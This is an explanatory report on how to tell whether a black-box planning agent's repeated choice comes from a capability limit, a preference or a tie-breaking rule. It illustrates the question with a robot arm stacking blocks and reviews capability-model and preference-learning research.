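# Telling what a planning agent cannot do from what it prefers not to do or picks by a tie-breaking rule

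## Why a planning agent may always choose the same plan

A planning agent is a system that takes a goal and chooses a sequence of actions, or plan, to reach it. Some planning agents search through possible plans before they act, some follow a rule learned from practice, and some leave the choice to a language model. Most goals allow more than one plan, but an agent may choose the same one every time. It may be unable to carry out the alternatives, it may be able to but rank them lower, or it may rank all the plans equally and choose by some detail of its program. An observer cannot tell these cases apart while conditions stay the same, but can when something blocks the usual plan or the task changes.

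The difficulty is greatest with a black-box agent, which people can give tasks to and watch but whose inner workings they cannot inspect. In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) present a method for learning what such systems can do, and they describe separating preferences from "genuine structural constraints" as an open challenge.

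### A robot arm and three blocks

A table holds three blocks, A, B and C, and someone repeatedly asks a robot arm to put A on one of the other two. In every observed case, the arm puts A on C when C is clear (nothing sits on it) and on B when a lid covers C. The pattern comes from a planner that Bramblett and colleagues tested in a simulated blocks world. The lid and the numbers below are additions to make the reasoning easier to follow.

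In planning research, a *state* is the full list of facts that hold at one moment, such as that A is on the table, C is clear and the gripper is empty. An *action* turns one state into another. It has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. *PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) describes a software library of planning problems whose blocks world has a "put-down" action. Its precondition is that the gripper is holding the block. Its effects are that the block is on the table with nothing on it and the gripper is empty. A *goal* is a condition on states, here that A rests on B or on C. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that would reach the goal from the current state.

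Costs let an agent compare valid plans. Suppose that lifting a clear block costs 2, carrying the held block over another clear block costs 2, and lowering it onto whatever is underneath costs 1. The arm has no action that moves the lid. With the lid off, two valid plans cost 5, since the arm can lift A, carry it over either B or C, and lower it. Infinitely many other valid plans cost more, because the arm can first lift A and set it back down any number of times. With the lid on C, the only plan that costs 5 is the one that puts A on B.

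A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) represents a deterministic policy as a function from states to actions, and uses a separate transition function to give the state each action leads to. When the arm holds A, its policy is to carry A over C if C is clear and over B if the lid covers C.

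### Four causes of one pattern

When the lid is on C, the arm puts A on B, so B can bear the weight, the gripper can reach it, and whatever produces the arm's plans can produce that one. This rules out any explanation on which the arm can never put A on B. But the arm has never put A on B when C is clear, so it may be unable to do so in that state. An inability that explained this pattern would have to disappear when the lid is put on C and return when it is taken off.

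A *hard capability limit* is therefore defined for a given state, as an outcome that the agent cannot bring about from that state, whatever anyone asks of it or offers it. The limit can lie in the environment or in the agent.

An *environment limit* means that no valid plan using the agent's available actions achieves the outcome. Suppose there is only one lid, and a technician puts it on either B or C before every run. Whenever C is clear, the lid is on B, so no series of lifts, carries and lowerings can end with A on B. An observer who notes only whether C is clear would record the familiar pattern but miss the reason for it.

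With an *agent limit*, a valid plan exists, but the agent cannot find it or cannot carry it out within its resources. Verma and colleagues illustrate the underlying distinction between actions and capabilities with a video game. The agent's actions are keystrokes, while its capabilities, such as defeating a monster, depend on how it plans and learns to use those keystrokes. An update to the algorithm can therefore change the capabilities without changing the keystrokes. For the arm, suppose that C has a polished top. With the lid off, glare disrupts the camera, so the arm misjudges where B is and drops A on the table. An arm that learned by trial and error would give up on B in those conditions and go to C. The limit may also be in the planning. A search program that must stop after a few hundred states may spend them all on arrangements that involve C. With the lid on, there are fewer arrangements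 to try, and the program finds the plan for putting A on B in time.

A *preference* means that the agent can carry out both plans and ranks one above the other. If B is farther away, so that carrying A there costs 3 instead of 2, the plan onto B costs 6 and the plan onto C costs 5. The arm chooses C while C is clear. When the lid is on C, the arm chooses B, which at 6 is the lowest-cost plan left. Calling this a preference does not imply that the agent wants or feels anything. The ranking may be in a table of costs, in a reward, or somewhere in the weights of a trained network. The size of the gap does not affect what an observer sees, because the arm would act the same way whether the plan onto B cost 5.01 or 1,000.

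A *tie-breaking rule* picks among plans that the agent ranks equal, and it is often an accident of the code or the input order. If both plans have a cost of 5, listing C before B in the planner's problem file can be enough to make the arm move A to C every time.

Under these definitions, an agent has a preference between two plans only if it can carry out both. If an arm ranks C above B but cannot put A on B, it has a limit, and its ranking does not affect where it puts A.

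The single-lid example is contrived, and on an ordinary table most people would guess that the arm's choice came from a preference or a tie-breaking rule. They may well be right, but they would be relying on what they know about tables and robot arms, because nothing the arm has done favours one cause over another.

### How a search settles a tie

Ties are easy to overlook because descriptions of planning algorithms often omit them. A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, is a standard algorithm for finding a lowest-cost path from a start to a goal. It keeps an open list of states it has reached but not yet explored. Each state on the list has a value *g*, the cost of the best path found to it so far, and a value *h*, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Their sum, *f* = *g* + *h*, estimates the total cost of a plan through that state. A* takes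 the state with the lowest *f* off the list. If that state satisfies the goal, the search ends and returns the path. Otherwise, A* expands the state by adding to the list every state that one further action can reach. As long as *h* never overestimates the remaining cost, the path to the first goal state taken off the list has the lowest possible cost.

Several states can share the lowest *f*, so the program needs further criteria to choose between them. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, write the full rule as an ordered list, for example [*f*, *h*, fifo]. The program finds the states with the lowest *f*, keeps those with the lowest *h*, and if several are left, takes the one that was added first ("first in, first out"). The last criterion has to leave exactly one state, and other programs use lifo, which takes the newest state, or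 a random draw.

In this example, A* runs with [*f*, *h*, fifo] on the arm's problem, with no lid on the table. *h* is exact, so it equals the true remaining cost. The input file lists the action "carry over C" above "carry over B", and the program adds new states in the file's order.

| Step | State that A* takes off the list | States that it adds (*g* + *h* = *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on the table (0 + 5 = 5) | A in the gripper (2 + 3 = 5); B in the gripper (2 + 6 = 8); C in the gripper (2 + 6 = 8) |
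| 2 | A in the gripper | A over C (4 + 1 = 5); A over B (4 + 1 = 5) |
| 3 | A over C | A on C (5 + 0 = 5) |
| 4 | A on C | none: the goal holds and the search ends |

If the arm lifted B or C first, it would have to put that block back, at a cost of 1, before handling A at the usual cost of 5. Those states have *f* = 8 and never reach the front of the list. A* also drops any move that leads back to a state it has already reached at a lower cost, such as lowering A onto the table again. Step 2 produces a tie between "A over C" and "A over B", which have the same *f* and the same *h*. The fifo criterion picks "A over C" because one line in a file caused that state to enter the list first. In step 4, "A on C" beats "A over B", which is still in the list, on *h*, and the search returns the plan that puts A on C.

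Swapping the two lines in the file makes "A over B" enter first, so the arm puts A on B even though every number in the table stays the same. Replacing fifo with lifo instead has the same result, because "A over B" is then the newest entry. With both changes, the agent picks C again. If the lid is on C, the precondition of "carry over C" fails, so step 2 adds only "A over B" and the arm puts A on B whatever the order. A tie-breaking rule can therefore reproduce the whole pattern without any limit or preference.

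In this run the planner stopped before it generated any state in which A sits on B. Someone who looked in its log for a finished plan that puts A on B would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the planner had tried and failed to find one.

A more thorough search would not remove the tie either. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, includes a result about A\* searches that give the estimate less weight, with *f* = *g* + α*h* and α below 1. If *h* is above zero everywhere except at goals, and never falls by more than the cost of the step taken, then every tie-breaking rule expands the same set of states. The arm's problem meets these conditions. With α = ½, "A over C" and "A over B" both have *f* = 4.5, and the program expands both before it accepts any goal at 5. It then has two complete plans with the same cost, one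 onto C and one onto B, and still returns the one that entered the list first. The theorem shows only that the search effort is equal, so the returned plan can still depend on the order.

The algorithm in the 1968 paper resolves ties "arbitrarily", except that a goal always wins. Asai and Fukunaga looked at how later programs break ties. One code library takes the newest entry first but does not document this. They think it does so because the way it stores its open list makes the newest entry easy to fetch. Fast Downward, a leading planner, took the oldest entry first at the time. They could find no published reason for this and guessed that it came from the planner's habit of alternating between several open lists. If they are right, an arm could keep choosing C for years because of a programmer's choice of data structure. Researchers have also tested how the order of a planner's input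 affects performance and energy use, including in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) and *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning* (2026).

Exact ties between plans are common in simulated planning problems. The environments of Silver and Chitnis give a reward of 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise, and as of September 2020 their library did not support action costs. Two plans of the same length that reach the goal are therefore tied unless the agent has its own way of ranking them.

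### Why the choice repeats for ever

When actions can have chance outcomes, a single sequence of steps is not enough, so planners compute a policy that covers every state they might reach. LAO*, the algorithm that produced the block pattern, does this. *Symbolic Heuristic Search for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Feng and Hansen, 2002) describes a variant in which it is easy to see where ties occur. For each state *s* and action *a*, the program computes a value V(*s*, *a*), which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever follows. It then takes the highest of these values, M(*s*), and gives the state an action for which V(*s*, *a*) = M(*s*), "breaking ties arbitrarily".

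For the arm, costs are negative rewards and outcomes are not random. When the arm holds A and both other blocks are clear, "carry over C" is worth −2 − 1 = −3. "Carry over B" is also worth −3, so both satisfy the condition. The program writes only one of them into the policy, say "carry over C", and the policy doesn't record that the other was equally good.

A deterministic policy that depends only on the state gives one action for each state, so a robot arm following it takes the same action every time it returns to the same state. An A* planner that starts afresh for every request also repeats its plan, provided that its code and input do not change. We can learn something from a person's consistency, because someone who did not care which of two doors to use would probably use the other one now and then. But a program that is indifferent between two plans may still choose the same one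 every time.

Suppose that any two of the four causes each come with a deterministic policy that yields the observed pattern. Under either cause, the probability that the next run with C clear will end with A on C is 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing *n* such runs multiplies the prior odds between the two causes by 1ⁿ/1ⁿ, which is 1, so more runs from the same state do not help an observer distinguish them. Somebody who thought a preference twice as likely as a tie-breaking rule before the first run should still think it twice as likely after a million.

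The argument depends on all of its conditions. If the arm's planner used a random draw instead of fifo as its final tie-breaker, step 2 of the search would send A to B in about half the runs, and the probability of ten runs in a row onto C would be 1 in 1,024. A short series of observations can therefore all but rule out a fresh random draw on each run, but not a program that restarts its random number generator from the same seed every time. A policy that keeps learning or takes the agent's past into account may change its choice without any visible change on the table. The observer may also treat different states as the same, as in the notes that left out the lid on B. If the gripper sometimes slips, the arm ends up in states that nobody has seen before, where its next action gives the observer new information.

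The order of the options can affect which action a language model chooses, even though the model has no open list or table of costs. The model computes the probability of each possible answer from its entire input. Bramblett and colleagues describe an agent built on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The agent receives a picture of the blocks, their colours, the current objective and the set of legal actions, and it returns the action to execute. Any set of actions in a prompt has an order and a wording, and both are part of the input. If two placements are almost equally probable, the model may choose "put A on C" because it is first in the list or because its wording is closer to that of the request.

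If the surrounding program always takes the most probable answer, the same picture and text should produce the same action each time, as with the arm. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, the action varies, and the influence of the options' order would show only in how often each option is chosen. Such an agent's policy therefore depends on the text of the prompt as well as the blocks on the table. It is also harder to say that the model ranked two options equal before their order had an effect, because it has nothing like the two *f*-values of 5 that an engineer can read from the arm's search.

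## The view that a model should record what the agent does, whatever the cause

Someone who asks the robot arm to stack A mostly wants to know where A will end up. A goes on C if C is clear, and on B if it isn't. These two rules are correct whether the arm has a limit, a preference or a tie-breaking rule, so a user who only wants to predict the arm in these states doesn't need to know the cause.

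Rules like these make up a *capability model*, a description of which outcomes an agent achieves when asked, from which states and with what probability. Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues at Arizona State University have developed several methods for learning such models from black-box agents. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, give the example of an elderly couple with a household robot that learns and adapts to their home. The couple need to know what the robot can do, what effects their commands will have, and under what conditions. A list of its motor actions would not be enough, because the outcome also depends on the planner. The planner may be a company secret or a trained network that nobody can interpret, but an assessor can describe outcomes without access to it and can write a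 new description after each software update.

### Why a description of the actions is not enough

The group began with actions. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a program that receives the names of an agent's actions, a simulator, and a vocabulary of facts that the user understands, such as "C is clear", and must work out each action's preconditions and effects. The preconditions can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or omit it, and the effects can make it true, make it false, or omit it, which gives nine combinations. Two are redundant, because an action that requires a fact to be true (or false) need not make it so. Seven combinations remain for each action and fact, so two actions and five facts give 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 280 million.

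The program narrows these down with queries. For each query, it takes two candidate descriptions that differ in one fact and uses an ordinary planner to find a starting state and a plan for which they predict different results. The agent then runs the plan in the simulator, and the program records how many steps the agent completed and what state it ended in. Suppose one candidate for the arm's "carry over B" action requires that C is not clear and the other does not. The program starts the arm with both blocks clear and gives it the plan "lift A, carry A over B". The arm stops after one step if the requirement is real and completes both steps otherwise. The program needed 48 queries to learn a blocks world with four actions and 535 to learn Freecell, a card game with ten actions. Verma and colleagues prove that it always finishes with descriptions that are functionally equivalent to the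 agent's own model, provided that the user's vocabulary can express that model.

The program supplies the plan in each query, so the arm never uses its ranking of plans or its tie-breaking rule. The resulting description is accurate about the actions, but it allows A to end up on either block, so a user who asks only for A to be stacked can't tell from it where A will go.

### How a habit can look like an inability

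In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, a 2022 conference paper, Verma and colleagues let the agent do its own planning. Their algorithm, iCaML, first gives the agent random tasks, each with a start and a goal, and records the states that the agent passes through. It then translates those states into the user's vocabulary, which is usually coarser. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the agent works with the colours of pixels, while the user's vocabulary has facts such as "the monster is alive". Many pixel states fit the same description, so iCaML keeps only the moments when the description changes. Each change becomes a candidate capability. iCaML then replaces the names of particular objects with variables, so that a rule about one cell of the game can apply to others.

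These early descriptions can lack conditions and effects, because they come from a limited number of runs. iCaML fills the gaps with waypoint queries, which are sequences of states (waypoints) that the agent has to reach. For each pair of neighbouring waypoints in turn, iCaML has the agent try to get from the first to the second by whatever means it has. It records "true" if the agent succeeds and "false" if it fails, and ends the query at the first failure. It then discards candidate descriptions that do not fit the response.

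Applied to the arm, this procedure can produce a misleading condition. Suppose iCaML has a record of the arm putting A on B while the lid was on C. It still has to determine whether "C is not clear" is a precondition of that action or is irrelevant. The two candidates make different predictions when C is clear, so iCaML starts the arm with both blocks clear and instructs it to reach a state in which A is on B and C is still clear. An arm that plans by A* search treats that state as its goal and reaches it, so iCaML records "true" and drops the condition. An arm that follows a fixed policy carries A to C, as it always does, and does not reach the state, so iCaML records "false". The candidate without the condition predicted success, so iCaML rejects it and keeps "C is not clear" as a precondition of putting A on B, in the same form as a physical requirement, such as that the gripper must be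 empty before the arm lifts a block.

Verma and colleagues ran into the mismatch behind this example when they tested iCaML on four simple video games. Some of their agents used A* search and others followed hand-written policies. The policy agents needed more queries in almost all cases, which the researchers attribute to many queries failing because the waypoints did not always match the policy. The search agents examined the whole state space for each query, so they failed only when no route existed. A policy agent could also fail when a route existed but its policy did not take it, and iCaML recorded "false" in either case.

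The condition on C is correct as a forecast, because the policy arm will not put A on B while C is clear. But it misleads a person who reads it as a statement of ability. Verma and colleagues, describing a learned capability in English, write that under certain conditions the player "can act to reach a state" with certain features. A reader would naturally conclude that the player cannot do so under other conditions.

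Their proofs protect better against overstating an ability than against understating one. One theorem guarantees that whenever a learned capability's preconditions hold, some sequence of actions leads to its effects. It assumes that the user's vocabulary can express a deterministic model of the agent, and that the agent can move between any two low-level states that look the same in that vocabulary. (In the Zelda game, the player must face the monster to defeat it. The vocabulary leaves out which way the player is facing, but the player can always turn round.) Another theorem guarantees that iCaML will eventually discover every capability, but only if each one has some chance of appearing in the agent's random runs. A policy that always carries A to C when C is clear, for example, never produces a run in which it puts A on B instead.

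The researchers also tested whether capability descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the Zelda agent's keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities. Each participant saw five pairs of game images and chose, from five options, the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that led from the first image to the second. After screening out low-quality responses, the researchers analysed 41 participants from the keystroke group and 43 from the capability group. The capability group was faster on all five questions, with *p* below 0.05 each time, and gave more correct answers. This supports the claim that capabilities are easier to reason with than keystrokes, but the two groups chose from different lists of answers, and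 a short list of capabilities is easier to check than a list of key presses. The questions also did not test whether participants took a learned condition to be a limit on what the agent can do or a habit of the agent.

### From fixed outcomes to probabilities

iCaML assumes that the same capability in the same state always has the same result. Verma and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023 with an algorithm called QACE. One of their examples is a café robot with a capability for picking up an item. The robot must have an empty arm and a charged battery, and must be where the item is. It then picks up the item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and changes nothing in the remaining 10%.

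QACE gives the agent a policy and has it run that policy several times, five in the experiments. One policy for the café robot is to pick up any item on the table, take it to the dishwasher and put it in. QACE first works out which effects are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting. If the agent cannot carry out a step, QACE starts again from another state and does not use the failure to choose between the candidate descriptions. It is therefore more cautious about failures than iCaML. But QACE also takes the names of the capabilities as given and composes the policy itself, so it does not test how the agent would combine those capabilities on its own.

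Across five simulated agents, the learned models came very close to the true ones. On the four agents where the researchers compared QACE with an earlier method, GLIB, QACE needed at most 4% as many samples to reach the accuracy at which one version of GLIB stopped improving. For the block pattern, QACE's main restriction is that each capability has one list of preconditions, all of which must hold, and one set of possible effects. A capability called "place A" could not have one outcome when C is clear and another when it isn't. If the lid were on C in half the runs, a model of this form could do no better than give each block a probability of one half, which would make a perfectly regular arm look random.

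### How PCML learns a capability model

PCML, the algorithm that Bramblett and colleagues introduced in December 2025, allows different outcomes under different conditions. Its capabilities start from *intents*, which are changes that someone can ask the agent to bring about, such as "A is on C". To find intents, PCML begins with a random walk in the simulator, records which facts become true or false at each step, and treats each change as something the agent might be able to achieve on request. It also adds the same change for other objects of the same type, so if A has moved onto C, "B is on C" becomes a candidate too.

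For each capability, PCML learns a set of rules. Each rule has a condition on the state, which can include alternatives joined by "or", and a list of possible effects with their probabilities. For the arm's "place A" capability, it would learn two rules. If C is clear, A goes on C with probability 1. If C isn't clear but B is, A goes on B with probability 1. The effects can differ from what the agent intended. If the gripper dropped A in one run out of ten, the rule would include that outcome with probability 0.1.

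PCML keeps two versions of the model while it learns. The *pessimistic* model contains only transitions that the agent has made, where a transition consists of a starting state, a requested capability and a resulting state. The *optimistic* model also contains transitions that the data have not yet ruled out. Suppose the arm has tried "place A" only with both blocks clear, and has put A on C every time. In the ordinary blocks world, which has no lids, C stops being clear when the arm puts B on it. For the state with B on C, the pessimistic model has no outcome for "place A", while the optimistic model still has A going onto C. This disagreement shows where PCML lacks data.

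PCML then builds a query to reach such a state. A query consists of a starting state, a policy that assigns a capability to each state, and a number of runs (25 in the experiments). The policy here could be to request "B is on C" first and then "place A". The agent decides how to carry out each request, so its planning affects the result. If A ends up on B in all 25 runs, both models gain the rule for that state.

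To find a good policy, PCML uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores sequences of choices by trying them many times in simulation. At each point in the tree it keeps two probability distributions over states, one for each model. Choosing a capability updates both. The reward is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of states. It is 0 if the models predict exactly the same thing and 1 if they have no predicted state in common. In state *s*, the search picks the capability *c* with the highest score

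UCT(*s*, *c*) = Q(*s*, *c*) + κ√(ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *c*)).

Q(*s*, *c*) is the search's current estimate of how much disagreement will follow from *c*. N(*s*) counts its visits to *s*, and N(*s*, *c*) counts how often it has tried *c* there. The second term is large for capabilities that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too soon on one that looked good at first. The constant κ, set to √2, controls the balance between the two terms. After 1,000 rounds, PCML builds the query's policy from the capabilities with the highest Q.

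Bramblett and colleagues built two versions. PCML-E keeps the full distributions, while PCML-S follows one sampled state at a time. PCML-S earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a state that only one of the models allows, because an agent that reaches such a state immediately proves the other model wrong. Both versions stop after 20 queries in a row add nothing new or when time runs out, and return the pessimistic model.

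The researchers prove five theorems. The first is that every transition in the pessimistic model is in the data, and every transition in the data is in both models. (The theorem's wording also claims that every transition in the optimistic model is in the data, but the proof does not establish this.) Another theorem shows that some finite set of further transitions would make the two models equivalent. The remaining three conclude that the learned model matches the agent's true one when the two models come to agree or the data grow without limit.

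These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The user's vocabulary has to be able to express the agent's true model. The theorem that the two models come to agree also assumes that PCML has sampled every possible effect of every capability in every state. Agreement alone is not enough, because both models can miss the same rare event. If the gripper slips once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 97.5% chance that 25 runs will include no slip. The probabilities become exactly right only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

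### What the learned models contained

The agents in the tests ranged from classical planners to language models. One moved around a 7×7 grid with locked doors, a key and patches of lava, and GPT-4.1-mini chose its actions. Another was SayCan, a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup, for which a small Llama model chose from a set of skills. The planner LAO* worked in several standard planning problems, including the blocks world. These are some of the capabilities that Bramblett and colleagues highlight:

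| Agent | Request | Learned outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini on the grid | Go to the north-west | Succeeds 10% of the time; also picks up a key and opens a door that it does not need |
| GPT-4.1-mini on the grid | Get the blue key, which is in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
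| LAO* in the blocks world | Place block A | Puts A on C if C is clear, otherwise on B |

These would be useful for an operator to know. Few people would guess that an agent that usually reaches the key from another part of the grid would fail when it starts next to it. That result also makes an environment limit unlikely, at least for part of the south-west. In a successful run from the north-west, the agent enters the south-west and reaches the key, so a valid plan must exist from the squares it crosses there. The cause must be something in how the language model handles the task, but the rule does not show whether the model fails to find the short plan or tends to do something else first.

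The 10% success rate for the north-west is also hard to classify, because PCML's vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent and the key were in. The agent may succeed one time in ten from every square in a quarter, or always from a few squares and never from the rest. If there are squares from which it never succeeds, it has a hard capability limit at those squares, which the average hides, even though it sometimes reaches the north-west from others.

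To measure accuracy, the researchers ran each agent through 1,000 episodes of 10 to 30 requests. For each transition that the agent made or the learned model predicted, they took the difference between its observed and predicted frequencies, then averaged these differences. Their baseline used the same learning procedure but chose its requests at random. PCML-S had about 60% less error than the baseline on the grid and about 20% less with SayCan. PCML-E had 60% less in Overcooked, a cooking game. In the blocks world, the baseline eventually reached the same accuracy but needed 19 times as many executions. The advantage was smaller for agents that behaved very erratically, such as SayCan, because PCML learned less from each query.

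The accuracy scores leave out much of the evidence about the agents' possible limits. Before the evaluation, the researchers removed every rule under which the agent failed to achieve the intent, and every capability they had never seen it achieve, to concentrate on what the agents could do. But a user would need rules such as "fails when it starts near the key" to spot a possible limit, and the accuracy scores do not show how reliable such rules are.

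### Why a converged model leaves the cause open

The "true model" in PCML's theorems is a set of probabilities, Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *c*), each giving the chance that the agent ends in state *s*′ when someone requests capability *c* in state *s*. It contains no costs or rankings. If the vocabulary covers only whether C is clear, the arm has the same true model for "place A" under all four causes of the block pattern, so PCML can converge perfectly and return the same model in each case.

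The search for informative queries cannot separate the causes. Bramblett and colleagues point out that the same search can test any hypotheses about a capability model against each other, not only the optimistic and pessimistic versions. An engineer could give it one model of an arm that prefers C and another of an arm that is indifferent and picks C because of its input file. Both models predict the same result for every available request, so the distance between their predictions is 0 everywhere in the search tree and no query receives a reward. The engineer would have to change what the models cover, for instance by adding the lid on B to the vocabulary or asking for B by name.

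When the researchers do explain a pattern, they draw on what they know about the agent. They call the LAO* result a "behavioral preference" and attribute it to the planner's internal tie-breaking and its fixed policy. In this report's terms, it is a tie-breaking rule, not a preference. They could identify it because they knew which planner they were testing. Similarly, they attribute some of SayCan's failures to its object detector, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. Recognising this as an agent limit requires knowledge of the detector.

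A defender of capability models can accept all of this. The model predicts what the agent will do in the states that PCML has covered, and for many users that is enough. Going beyond those states is harder. In an earlier version, Bramblett and colleagues tried to generalise the learned rules by replacing particular objects and places with variables, as iCaML does, but the resulting models were inaccurate. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others that were connected in the same way, so a rule learned in one place did not apply to a similar one. PCML therefore learns separate rules for particular objects and places.

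Knowing the cause could help fill that gap. Suppose someone adds two blocks, D and E, to the arm's table. If the arm chose C because it came first in the input file, an engineer could predict its choice between D and E by checking their order in the file. If it chose C because B was farther away, the engineer could measure the distances. The rules about B and C give no basis for choosing between these predictions. Bramblett and colleagues similarly describe telling "implicit or context-dependent preferences" from structural constraints as an open challenge in building capability models that both generalise and describe the agent accurately.

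## The view that preferences and constraints can be inferred from many choices

A graduate student who would rather fly may drive to every conference because he cannot afford the air fare. Someone who keeps a record of his trips will expect him to drive, and will be right until a grant pays for a flight. A capability model of the student would have the same weakness. Li, Cushing and colleagues (2009), in *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints*, use a case like this to distinguish what a person usually does from what he prefers. They compare his choices across situations that offered him different options to work out how he ranks the plans.

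### Correcting for what was possible

Their method starts from a list of records, each containing the plan the person carried out and the plans that were feasible at the time. It first groups records from the same or similar situations and counts how often the person chose each plan in each group. Suppose the student could go by plane or train on four occasions, and took the plane three times and the train once. In that group, the plane gets a weight of 3 and the train a weight of 1. On six other occasions he could go by train or bike, and he took the train five times and the bike once. A feasible plan that he never chose would get a tiny positive weight.

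The method then merges groups that share a plan. The train has a weight of 1 in the first group and 5 in the second, so the method multiplies every weight in the first group by 5. The merged group has weights of 15 for the plane, 5 for the train and 1 for the bike. If all three were possible, the student should choose the plane 15 times as often as the bike, although he has never had to choose between them. When two groups share several plans, the method scales by the average of the ratios. If no chain of shared plans connects two groups, the method keeps them separate and returns "unknown" for any comparison between a plan in one and a plan in the other.

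Finally, the method learns a probabilistic hierarchical task network, a kind of grammar, from the weighted plans. The grammar breaks a task such as "travel" into smaller steps, such as buying a ticket and getting in, and gives each way of breaking it down a probability. The method can then rank plans that were not in the records, as long as they are built from the same steps.

Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, explain why multiplying the ratios is valid. Let U(*p*) be the probability that the person would choose plan *p* if every plan were feasible. When only the plans in a set F are feasible, the probability becomes

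P(*p* | F) = U(*p*) / Σ U(*q*), summing over every plan *q* in F.

The sum is the same for every plan in F, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The odds of plane over train are U(plane)/U(train) whatever else is available, and the student's odds of 3 and 5 multiply to 15. This assumes that preferences and feasibility are independent. Li and colleagues mention the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A student who stopped liking planes because he could not afford them would violate the assumption in the same way.

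### How well the correction worked

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true rankings they knew. They made the users' least preferred plans feasible most often, so a user frequently had to take the best of several bad options. After training the model, they drew pairs of plans and used it to predict which plan in each pair the user preferred. A prediction scored 1 if it matched the true ranking and -1 if it didn't, and a pair with no prediction scored 0, so guessing would average 0 and a perfect model would average 1.

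| Simulated user | Training records | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, which delivers packages by truck and plane | 550 | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| Gold Miner, in which a robot clears rocks to reach gold | 600 | 0.605 | 0.706 |

The researchers also generated users at random. With enough records, the version with rescaling recovered almost all of these users' preferences. The version without it did slightly worse than guessing, because it had learned which plans were common, and those were the plans the users liked least. Only the version with rescaling could decline to answer, which might have favoured it, but scoring a refusal as −1 did not change the results significantly.

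The improvement was smaller in Gold Miner because the user's strategy there repeats steps, such as shooting at rocks until the gold is in the next cell. Repetition makes the grammar harder to learn, which lowers the score with rescaling. Repetition also helps the version without rescaling, because each further repetition makes a plan less probable in any grammar of this type. The learner therefore correctly ranks two plans that differ only in the number of repetitions, even if its probabilities are wrong.

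The researchers built the simulated users to satisfy the correction's assumptions, so these results show that it works when those assumptions hold. They did not test it on real people. They also gave the method the set of feasible plans, which they generated at random because they had not yet connected a planner. A planner could list the valid plans in each situation, but might include some that the agent cannot find or carry out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person may choose a less preferred plan because he has not noticed a better one.

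If glare from C makes the robot arm in the blocks example misjudge where B is, a planner would still list putting A on B as feasible. The arm never does this while C is clear, so the method would infer a strong preference for C. The method can correct for an environment limit that someone has specified, but it treats an agent limit as a preference.

The method does better when there is a single lid, which is always on either B or C. The only feasible placement is C in one situation and B in the other, so the two groups share no plan and the method correctly returns "unknown".

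The ordinary case, where C is sometimes covered and B never is, causes a different problem. The method treats two situations as similar if one set of feasible plans contains the other, so it would pool the runs in which both blocks were clear with those in which only B was. If the lid was on C in 100 of 200 runs, B and C would each get a weight of 100, and the arm would seem indifferent between them. An engineer could fix this by leaving out the runs where the arm had no choice. C would then have a weight of 100 and B almost none, which the method would treat as a very strong preference for C. But an arm that ranks the blocks equally and always takes the first one in its input file would produce the same counts if C were listed first.

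### Learning preferences when the hard constraints are known

Another approach is to show someone two plans that both work and ask which is better. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a household robot that sets a table. The robot already knows its actions and its goal. The goal is a *hard constraint* because the task fails if it isn't met. The robot must learn the user's *soft constraints*, which are conditions the user would like a plan to meet but can do without. The paper covers three kinds: whether cupboards and other receptacles end up open or closed, how many of them the robot operates, and the order in which it does its subtasks.

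In each query, the user watches two runs that both reach the goal, then picks one or answers "no preference". Since both runs succeed, inability cannot explain the choice, and "no preference" lets the user report a tie. But a single choice can still be ambiguous. If the robot closes the cupboards and puts out snacks before dishes in one run, but leaves the cupboards open and puts out dishes first in the other, a user who picks the first run may care about the cupboards, the order or both. Narcomey and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the probability of each possible preference from a series of answers. They describe the results as promising for simulated users, even when those users sometimes chose the run that fitted their preferences less well.

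The method learns what a person wants from a robot, so it doesn't directly explain a robot's own choices. An engineer could ask a black-box agent a similar question only if the agent could answer it, and would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Taking the goal as given and inferring what is off limits

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy that earns as much total reward as possible. *Inverse* reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero.

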